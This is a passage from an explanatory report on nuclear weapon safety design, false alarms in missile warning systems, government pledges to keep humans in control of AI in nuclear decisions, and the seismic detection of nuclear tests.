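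Isolation means enclosing the parts that can fire the detonators in an "exclusion region" whose barriers keep out stray energy, such as electricity from lightning, damaged wiring or the weapon's own batteries. When the crew uses the weapon, arming power enters through two strong links, each a rugged switch that stays open in a crash or fire and closes only when it receives the right signal.

Incompatibility means using a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The 28-volt signal that armed many older bombs is common in aircraft, so a crossed wire could supply it. A strong link instead responds to a distinctive pattern of pulses. A crew member's deliberate input produces the signal for the first link, and the weapon's sensors produce the signal for the second if they detect the right flight path. A fall like the one at Goldsboro might at worst close the second link, but the first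 would stay open.

Inoperability covers accidents so severe that the barriers themselves fail. A hot enough fire melts any switch, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to work and that breaks permanently before the strong links do. In Donnell's example, the weak link is a capacitor that fails at about 300 degrees Fahrenheit, while the strong link holds until about 1,100 degrees, so the weapon is already inoperable when the strong link fails. Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel around it.

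Safety depends more on the order in which the components fail than on the severity of the accident. The hardest case is a fire that heats one side of the weapon, because the strong link could reach 1,100 degrees while the capacitor is still cool. A small fire of this kind could be more dangerous than one that engulfs the whole bomb.

With this approach, engineers do not have to predict every possible accident or prove safety by testing complete weapons, which would be infeasible. To be 95 percent confident that a device fails less than once in 1,000 trials, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, the number is about 3 million. Wolfgang's own estimate is lower, at tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but that is still far more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons. Anyone who set numerical safety limits for AI systems would also have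 difficulty running enough trials.

### What two independent barriers are worth

Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, were confident that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail in an accident is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is Walske's limit for accidents. This is why weapons with ENDS have two strong links.

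The calculation is wrong if one cause can defeat both links, such as a shared manufacturing flaw or a blow that crushes both. If *p* is the chance that one link fails and *b* is the fraction of those failures whose cause defeats every link at once, the chance that two links both fail is about *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)². The table uses *p* = 1/1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two links fail, per million accidents | Three links fail, per million accidents |
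|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 percent | 2 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 11 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 101 | 100 |

If one failure in 100 has a shared cause, the risk is 11 times Walske's limit. A third link of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause defeats it too. Making the barriers different from one another helps more, which is why there are two signals from separate sources and a weak link that depends on the properties of a material. But nobody can measure *b* for accidents that have not happened. Stevens objects to multiplying probabilities in this way because it can miss errors that carry over from one term to the next. Drell and colleagues also thought it physically impossible to confirm limits like one in a million for every contingency.

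The way a military unit operates a weapon can also remove a barrier. The first bomb with ENDS went onto F-4 fighters on quick reaction alert in Europe, but the old aircraft could not send the special signal to the strong link in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground as late as possible. The Air Force instead decided to have crews use a bypass switch on the bomb's case when they loaded it. The bombs then stood on alert with one of their two safety features disabled, which by the panel's figures raised the risk in an accident from one in a million to about 1 in 1,000.

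### Explosives and cores that limit contamination

ENDS blocks the electrical route to a nuclear explosion, but a crash or fire can still set off the high explosive directly. That detonation scatters plutonium even if the warhead is one-point safe, and it turns much of the plutonium into particles fine enough to inhale. Drell and colleagues estimated that such a detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometers downwind and cost more than half a billion dollars to clean up, whereas a fire without a detonation would contaminate about one square kilometer.

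Insensitive high explosive is much less likely than conventional high explosive to detonate accidentally. A charge of about a thousandth of an ounce can set off conventional explosive, but insensitive explosive needs more than four ounces. Conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles per hour, and insensitive explosive only at 1,200 to 1,300. The main benefit of insensitive explosive is preventing contamination, but it also reduces the chance of a nuclear yield.

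A fire-resistant pit is a warhead core with a metal shell that can contain molten plutonium. Designs current in 1990 could withstand a fuel fire of about 1,000 degrees Celsius for several hours. The shell fails if the high explosive detonates, so it is useful mainly in weapons with insensitive explosive. It may also fail if a crash punctures it or if missile propellant burns around it, since propellant fires can reach about 2,000 degrees.

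Insensitive explosive releases only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. This was a serious obstacle for artillery shells, which have to fit inside a gun barrel. The Navy faced the same tradeoff in 1983 when it chose the warhead for its new Trident II submarine missile. Insensitive explosive would have meant a somewhat lower yield, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The Navy kept conventional explosive, in part because submarines and their bases are isolated from the public. But the eight warheads sat around a rocket stage whose propellant could detonate. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

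### The Drell panel and Ray Kidder

In the spring of 1990 the weapons laboratories warned that the Air Force should not keep SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile, on bombers on runway alert. They also called for urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells. The House Armed Services Committee asked the physicists Sidney Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate.

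Officials had heard warnings about SRAM-A since 1974, but the missile stayed on alert until June 1990, after the concerns became public. That December, the panel reported that 52 percent of the stockpile had ENDS and only 25 percent had insensitive explosive. New three-dimensional computer simulations had shown that, for some warheads, an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely than designers had believed. The panel recommended ENDS for every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits for every bomb and cruise missile that aircraft carry. It saw no technical reason for delay.

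Its most ambitious proposal was to research new warhead designs, such as one that would keep the plutonium in a hardened capsule, away from the explosive, until the crew armed the weapon. If the explosive went off before then, it could not cause a nuclear yield or a large release of plutonium.

President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser had cited safety as a reason to keep testing nuclear weapons, so some members of Congress asked Ray Kidder whether safer weapons would require more tests. Kidder, a Livermore physicist, had already disputed the weapons laboratories' case against a test ban. He sent a preliminary reply in September 1990 and a longer report in July 1991.

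Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, graded warheads from A, for those with ENDS, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit, to D, for those with none of the three. He estimated that adding insensitive explosive to a type of warhead would take about six nuclear tests, and that adding a fire-resistant pit to a type that already had the explosive would take about three. Upgrading every type that would remain in 1995 under the existing retirement schedule would take about 80 tests for the explosive alone, or 100 for both features. Retiring the older weapons sooner would reduce these totals to 20 and 40. Replacing the three types of missile warhead that lacked insensitive explosive would take 10 to 20 tests, depending on how far existing designs could be reused.

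Von Hippel writes in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* that the two reports largely agreed about the problems in the existing weapons and the short-term fixes. Both called for modern electrical systems, which Kidder noted would need no nuclear tests. Both also recommended that the government reconsider the rule that one-point safety must not depend on a separate device. Kidder argued that a one-point-safe warhead can still give a large yield if an accident fires all its detonators together, whereas a mechanical device, such as a neutron-absorbing wire inside the hollow core, could prevent both kinds of explosion.

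Kidder and the panel disagreed over the separated capsule. Kidder replied that the laboratories had studied it for at least 15 years without a practical result. He said it would make warheads larger, heavier and less dependable, and would require a very large number of tests. He doubted that the small gain in safety would justify the cost. Von Hippel attributes the disagreement partly to the questions the two sides were asked and partly to their politics. Kidder thought a test ban was important. The panel did not discuss arms control, but apparently feared that a plutonium accident could turn the public against nuclear deterrence.

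Kidder had the stronger case on the narrow technical question, because even the panel did not know whether the new designs would be practical. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which ruled out the long test series the designs would have needed.

Kidder's cheaper alternative to fire-resistant pits is more open to doubt. He proposed banning peacetime flights with nuclear weapons and keeping armed aircraft away from active runways, refueling and engine starts. This would have avoided both tests and the rebuilding of many bombs. But the panel had warned that unsafe weapons kept in reserve would be most dangerous in a severe crisis, when crews would hurry to load them onto aircraft. A peacetime rule would no longer apply then, but a fire-resistant pit would still be in the bomb.

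The Navy also fixed part of the Trident problem by changing a procedure. After the panel's report, it began attaching the warheads only once the missile was inside its launch tube, so that a missile dropped during loading could not set them off.

### Why no accident produced a nuclear yield

The 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are too few to confirm a figure like one in a million. By the same arithmetic as for the coded locks, they are compatible with a chance of a nuclear explosion as high as 9 percent per accident. They are even weaker evidence because some of them involved weapons with no core inside.

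The accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule happened before ENDS existed, but older design work deserves some credit for their outcomes. At Palomares and Thule the high explosive detonated without producing a nuclear yield, as the designers of a one-point-safe warhead intend. These two accidents are the best real-world evidence that this part of the design worked, but they are too few to distinguish a very safe warhead from a moderately safe one.

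Much of the later improvement probably came from exposing fewer weapons to accidents. Aircraft were involved in 84 percent of the accidents, and the only two that caused widespread contamination happened during airborne alert flights. Those flights ended partly for reasons other than safety. Stevens writes that the Air Force had already cut them back after Palomares, supposedly because they were expensive and long-range missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. The crash at Thule then ended them.

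Retirement removed many of the least safe weapons. Kidder found that 60 percent of the warhead types without insensitive explosive, a fire-resistant pit or full electrical protection were due to leave the stockpile within five years. The figure would rise to 100 percent if the short-range weapons were also retired, as he expected after German reunification and the end of the Warsaw Pact. Political change reduced the risk from these weapons more than any new device did, although the laboratories' warnings and the panel's findings gave officials a reason to act quickly.

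Luck mattered most in the early 1960s, when many armed bombers were in the air and engineers still relied on untested assumptions. Before the Goldsboro crash, Sandia had designed a modification that would have improved how the bombs responded to such an accident. The kits were in the supply system, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the crash, the Air Force took that type of bomb off alert until crews had made the change. Classification rules kept Stevens from describing what engineers found in the recovered parts, so his account does not establish how close either bomb came to a nuclear explosion.

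## False alarms in missile warning systems

Coded locks and strong links let a properly ordered launch go ahead, so neither helps if a leader gives the order because he wrongly believes missiles are on their way. The early-warning system is meant to guard against that mistake. It consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect and assess a missile attack. The American system has produced false alarms since 1960, and the best public record of how they start and how officers catch them comes from those of 1979 and 1980.

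### How a warning reaches the president

After two false alarms in June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described how a warning traveled through the system at that time.

Infrared satellites would detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' exhaust. Computers would compare the signal with those of Soviet missiles the satellites had seen before. A few minutes later, radars would pick up the missiles themselves. Pave Paws radars on the coasts watched for missiles from submarines, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) watched for intercontinental missiles.

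All the sensors reported to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command center, that center's backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four command posts, but BMEWS reported only to NORAD, so the other three saw its data only after NORAD's computers had processed it.

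When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference by telephone. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Held from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 for routine events, 147 for possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
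| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, then or earlier |

The duty officers assessed a possible threat about eight times a month, and none was an attack. Other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a missile's exhaust, and the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a real missile.

Warning time was short because an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System's radars about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner and destroy radars and command posts, so Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft at the first sign of trouble.

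### Why a warning needs two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor based on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, must confirm an attack warning. A glint of light that triggers a false alarm in an infrared satellite should not trigger one in a radar.

In a hypothetical example, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, it would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so about 0.1 percent of its alarms would be real. If a second sensor were equally accurate but its errors had unrelated causes, both would give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). There would be about one real double alarm in the same period, so about half of all double alarms would be real.

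The example understates the benefit in one respect, because two errors on the same day rarely happen at the same time. If both alarms must also occur in the same 15-minute period, a double alarm is real about 99 percent of the time.

False alarms are more dangerous in a crisis because leaders may overestimate the chance of attack. A leader who thinks the daily chance has risen to one in 1,000 would give a single sensor's alarm about a 50% chance of being real. If the actual chance is still one in a million, the alarm is almost certainly false.

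As with a warhead's two strong links, the benefit shrinks quickly if one cause can affect both channels.

| Share of false alarms that appear in both channels | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 50 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 33 percent |
| 1 percent | 8 percent |
| 10 percent | 1 percent |
| All | 0.1 percent |

Dual phenomenology also takes time. If officers wait for the northern radars to confirm what the satellites have detected, they use up 10 to 15 of the 30 minutes.

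### The Moon echo of 1960

In October 1960, before the United States had warning satellites, the new BMEWS radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the Moon. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, much longer than it takes to return from a missile. If a radar sends more pulses in the meantime, it can match the echo to a later pulse and place the object far too close.

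NORAD's officers quickly recognized the report as false. They were reportedly also reassured that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made it an odd time for Moscow to attack. Engineers reportedly then changed the system to reject echoes from the moon. That fixed one known error, but the officers still had only one kind of sensor.

### Test data in the live system, November 1979

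By 1979 the United States had both warning satellites and radars, but a single computer fault still produced a convincing false alarm. On November 9, software simulating a massive Soviet strike was running as a test on NORAD's main computers, the 427M system. The simulated data somehow passed into the live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

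Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the test software belonged on the computer and nobody could explain how its output reached the live displays. Hartinger (1980), the commander of NORAD, wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of tests had been unable to replicate the failure. He did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

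The false data entered the system between the sensors and the displays. A fault there can make satellites and radars appear to agree, even though they rely on different physics (the bottom row of the table above). The sensors themselves were still independent and had detected nothing. NORAD's officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false warning very probable almost from the start.

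The obvious remedy was to test software on a separate computer. NORAD had asked for one before the alarm, but the request was denied for "lack of funds." Afterwards, the Air Force built a test facility outside the mountain for $16 million. Hart and Goldwater write that the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

### A failed chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on June 3, 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and then the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

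Within minutes the officers decided that the data were wrong. None of the sensors had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts did not match. The direct feeds from the satellites and Pave Paws were crucial because the false data came only over the line from NORAD.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such conferences routinely prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and this time it took off even though NORAD had just confirmed that nothing was coming.

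The fault was in a device that put NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 might become 002 or 200. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), reports that a smaller version of the same fault had occurred on May 28.

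NORAD tried to reproduce the error by running its computers as they had been on June 3. The error recurred during this test on June 6, and SAC's crews had to start their engines again.

The chip's 46-cent price became the best-known detail of the story. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Laboratories also ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. The chip probably did fail, but the more serious mistake was using a message one digit away from an attack warning as a routine line check. Any failure in that part of the system could have had the same effect.

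One famous false alarm may have happened in either November 1979 or June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November, while *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) dates it to June. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November. The hour fits June better, and the chip that failed that month could have produced the number 2,200.

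### What the repairs achieved

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the repairs in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The main changes were these:

- Programmers now developed and tested software at the separate facility, which worked like the system inside the mountain, so test data could not reach the live displays.
- NORAD replaced the filler messages with ordinary communications tests that contained no missile counts.
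- New programs traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts. Before this, they had no way of knowing.
- NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning.

Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the numbers differ, the message changed on the way. The check cannot catch an error that was in the message before the sender's calculation, so NORAD also needed the programs that traced messages from the start.

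SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning or until data directly from the sensors showed an attack.

GAO thought these steps should prevent false alarms like those of November 1979 and June 1980, but it did not expect them to prevent all false alarms. In October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the possible impact area of one seemed to include part of the United States. In both cases a sensor detected a real object, and GAO wrote that no system could cover every exception.

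GAO blamed NORAD's obsolete computers on divided management and an order from the Joint Chiefs to use standard military computers that did not suit the task. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow procurement rules, but GAO found no evidence for this. The 427M system, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, was about five years late. GAO's explanation is better documented, because GAO showed that buying the equipment took the normal 34 months and that the delays came afterwards.

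Four years later GAO was less reassuring. It testified that the causes of the earlier alarms had been addressed but that "the false events have not stopped" (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985). NORAD's computers and those of the other commands still processed data differently. An uninterruptible power supply, which GAO had called urgent in 1981, was still not ready. NORAD had planned to replace its main computers by 1988, but the replacements would now not arrive before 1992.

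Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. The repairs therefore seem to have worked mainly by stopping false alarms from spreading rather than by preventing them.

Sources disagree about how much danger there was. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, since people had evaluated the data correctly. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis." The senators are right about what happened on those nights, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted differently if a Soviet missile test or a serious dispute with Moscow had coincided with the alarm. Wright notes that the Soviet Union tested 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. At that rate, the chance of a test during any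 given half hour is roughly 1 in 300, which is small but much larger than the risks warhead designers were trying to exclude.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union had relied on its own infrared satellites for only about a year when they caused a false alarm. On the night of September 26, 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

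Petrov later said he judged the alarm false because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. But those radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon, so he had to decide before they could confirm or rule out an attack. Tensions were also high, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

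Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that missile exhaust would stand out against dark space. That night, the Sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up. Soviet engineers reportedly added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit, which made the same kind of reflection less likely to cause another false alarm, although both satellites still relied on infrared light.

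Most of what the public knows about the 1983 Soviet false alarm comes from Petrov's recollections, and officers above him would have had to pass on the warning before any launch. The incident is the clearest case of one person catching an error, but it does not prove that he alone prevented a war.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In January 1995, a research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile alarmed Russian radar crews. The radars had worked correctly, and the rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the crews.

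The alarm activated the briefcase that lets the Russian president authorize a nuclear launch, apparently for the first time. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Russia's satellites were little help because they covered American missile fields much better than the northern seas. Analysts disagree about how seriously Yeltsin took the warning.

Norway and Russia reportedly tightened their notification procedures after the rocket launch. The missing information was who had launched the rocket and why, which better radar would not have provided.

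### Hotlines and launch notices

Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages traveled. It carried text because leaders feared they would misunderstand each other by voice.

A communication link between governments helps only if they use it in time and believe each other. After the November 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned from the press that top American officials had supposedly not known of it. He wrote to Carter on November 14 that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger." The United States took 20 days to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, objected to the reply's tone. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency about them disturbed him.

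The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance. ECFR notes that China and Russia also have such an agreement, and that Britain and France announce launches voluntarily under an international code of conduct. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave Washington advance notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Notices take little effort and remove a cause of false alarms, but only if they reach the people who watch the radars, as the Norwegian case shows.

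In 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a joint data exchange center in Moscow. Russian and American officers would have sat together and seen warning data from both countries, so an officer with a puzzling signal could ask what the other side had detected. The center never opened, in part because the governments could not settle disputes over taxes and legal liability. It was technically simple compared with the warning systems it would have joined. The center would probably have been most useful in quiet periods, for resolving false alarms caused by a misread rocket or a glint seen by a satellite. It would probably have been least useful in a crisis, when each government might suspect the other of supplying false data.

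### Giving up launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing missiles after warning of an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This option is the main reason false alarms are so dangerous, because it forces a president to act on sensor data alone. Wright estimates that the president would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide, and compares the policy to tailgating on a freeway.

Defenders of prompt launch argue that land-based missiles sit in known silos, so an enemy could be tempted to destroy them in a surprise attack if the United States could not launch them in time. Critics answer that submarines would survive and could retaliate later. The main question is whether the added deterrence from the silo missiles outweighs the risk of launching them by mistake. William Perry, a former defense secretary, concluded that short decision times had arguably been necessary in the Cold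 War but were no longer justified. He wanted every country to take its missiles off prompt launch.

According to Blair, the United States added the option of launching on warning to its war plans in the late 1970s, which weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was under way or had already happened. Giving up the option would make false alarms much less dangerous, though no less frequent, because a president could wait to see whether anything exploded. A president can safely wait only if enough submarines and command posts would survive an attack, which depends on earlier engineering.

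The Soviet Union tried another way to guarantee retaliation. Its Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could send launch orders to missiles if it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions. A few officers in a deep bunker still had a role, but Blair was uneasy about how much of the process was automatic.

### Pledges to keep humans in control

Artificial intelligence could automate more of the warning process by sorting sensor data or advising leaders. Nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control, but their promises differ in scope. The table draws mainly on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

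| Date | Government | What humans are to control | Does it cover warning data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not stated |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not stated |
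| Spring 2026 | Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| November 2026 | United States and China, as an American official described it | Major military actions | Not stated |

The word "informing" matters most for false alarms because, in every case in this section, the faulty information came before any decision. A state could leave the final decision to a president and still let software determine what information the president sees.

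China's position on human control changed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in September, 60 of about 100 governments present endorsed a nonbinding text on human control, but China declined to sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later Xi and Biden affirmed the need for human control, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

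Attempts to widen the agreement have been less successful. About a third of the countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI signed a declaration on its use, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). At that spring's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, drafters removed a passage on AI in nuclear command that only Russia had opposed, InDepthNews reported. The conference then became the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

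The latest understanding came from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The declaration Trump and Xi issued with Putin that day, published by Xinhua, does not mention AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

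The governments have not agreed on what human control means, either. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target until an operator selects and authorizes it. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce human control.

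At a minimum, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, decision-makers must know when an assessment came from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Petrov met most of these conditions in 1983. He knew a computer had produced the warning and had grounds to doubt it, but he had very little time. A president with 10 minutes and a machine's summary of the evidence might formally make the decision but have no real chance to catch an error.

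The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, recommends in *Support for Space Security and Stability* that each nuclear-armed state review its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use. Such reviews need no treaty negotiation or verification, and a state could use them to check whether its warning data still reach commanders by more than one path.

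## Detecting nuclear tests by seismology

A government that has agreed to limit nuclear testing needs instruments that can detect explosions deep underground in other countries. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, and since then the main way to monitor them has been with seismometers, which record ground vibrations. American officials argued for three decades about whether seismometers were good enough to verify compliance with a stricter treaty, and several of the estimates used in that debate later proved badly wrong.

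### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Compressional waves, or P waves, push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, like sound in air, and reach a distant station first. Shear waves, or S waves, move the rock sideways and travel about 60 percent as fast as P waves. Surface waves spread along the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, which makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes much stronger S waves and surface waves.

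Analysts first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, then use the arrival times to calculate its location and depth. These rule out most events as possible nuclear tests. Hafemeister (2007) reports in *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* that about 70 percent of detected events happen under the oceans. The data center that serves the 1996 test-ban treaty also screens out any event it can confidently place more than 10 kilometers down, far deeper than anyone is likely to bury a bomb.

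For the remaining events, analysts compare the magnitude measured from P waves with the magnitude measured from surface waves. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the waves. In Nevada, surface waves from earthquakes were on average 0.8 units stronger than those from explosions with the same P-wave magnitude, or about six times as large. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) also describes an explosion in the Aleutian Islands with a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, when an earthquake with the same P-wave magnitude would have reached about 6.1.

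When the surface waves from a small explosion disappear in the background noise, analysts compare P and S waves at high frequencies, up to about 15 cycles a second, at stations within about 1,600 kilometers. High frequencies also make it harder to hide a test in the signal from an earthquake. On September 14, 1979, a group of seismometers in Norway recorded a distant earthquake, and an ordinary low-frequency plot showed nothing else. At higher frequencies, the same record contained a sharp spike from a half-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a first-hand account by three physicists, includes the plots.

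### From magnitude to yield

To estimate the size of an explosion, seismologists use a formula fitted to past tests of known yield:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

Here *m* is the P-wave magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons of TNT, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant *b* sets how fast magnitude grows with yield, and *a* depends mainly on how well the rock beneath the test site transmits the waves.

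Seismologists relate a nuclear test's seismic magnitude to its yield with the formula magnitude = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*Y*), where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives *b* as 0.75 for most tests above about 1 kiloton. It gives *a* as 4.45 for the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and 4.05 for Nevada. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy, so the same bomb produces a weaker signal there.

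Suppose the Soviet Union had tested a 150-kiloton weapon in Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada constant would solve 6.08 = 4.05 + 0.75 log *Y* and conclude that the yield was about 510 kilotons. A Nevada constant of 4.10 would give about 440 kilotons, and a 1981 formula for one type of Nevada rock, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, would give about 470. All three estimates are about three times the true yield.

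American scientists had already seen this error on their own territory. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Long Shot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### The 1958 conference of experts

When the first serious talks on a test ban began, seismologists had data from only one fully contained underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada in September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismometers had detected Rainier no farther than 250 miles (about 400 kilometers) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometers, based on a record from Alaska. But that record contained many signals of similar size from the same day, so even the revised claim was weak.

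Eastern and Western experts who met in Geneva in July and August 1958 saw few difficulties in detecting tests in the air or the oceans. For underground tests, the number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could handle underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts, which was meant to identify 90 percent of events of 5 kilotons or more.

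They disagreed about what to do with the other 10 percent, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 events a year and the American side at 100. Western delegates wanted an on-site inspection of every suspicious event. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with each member holding a veto.

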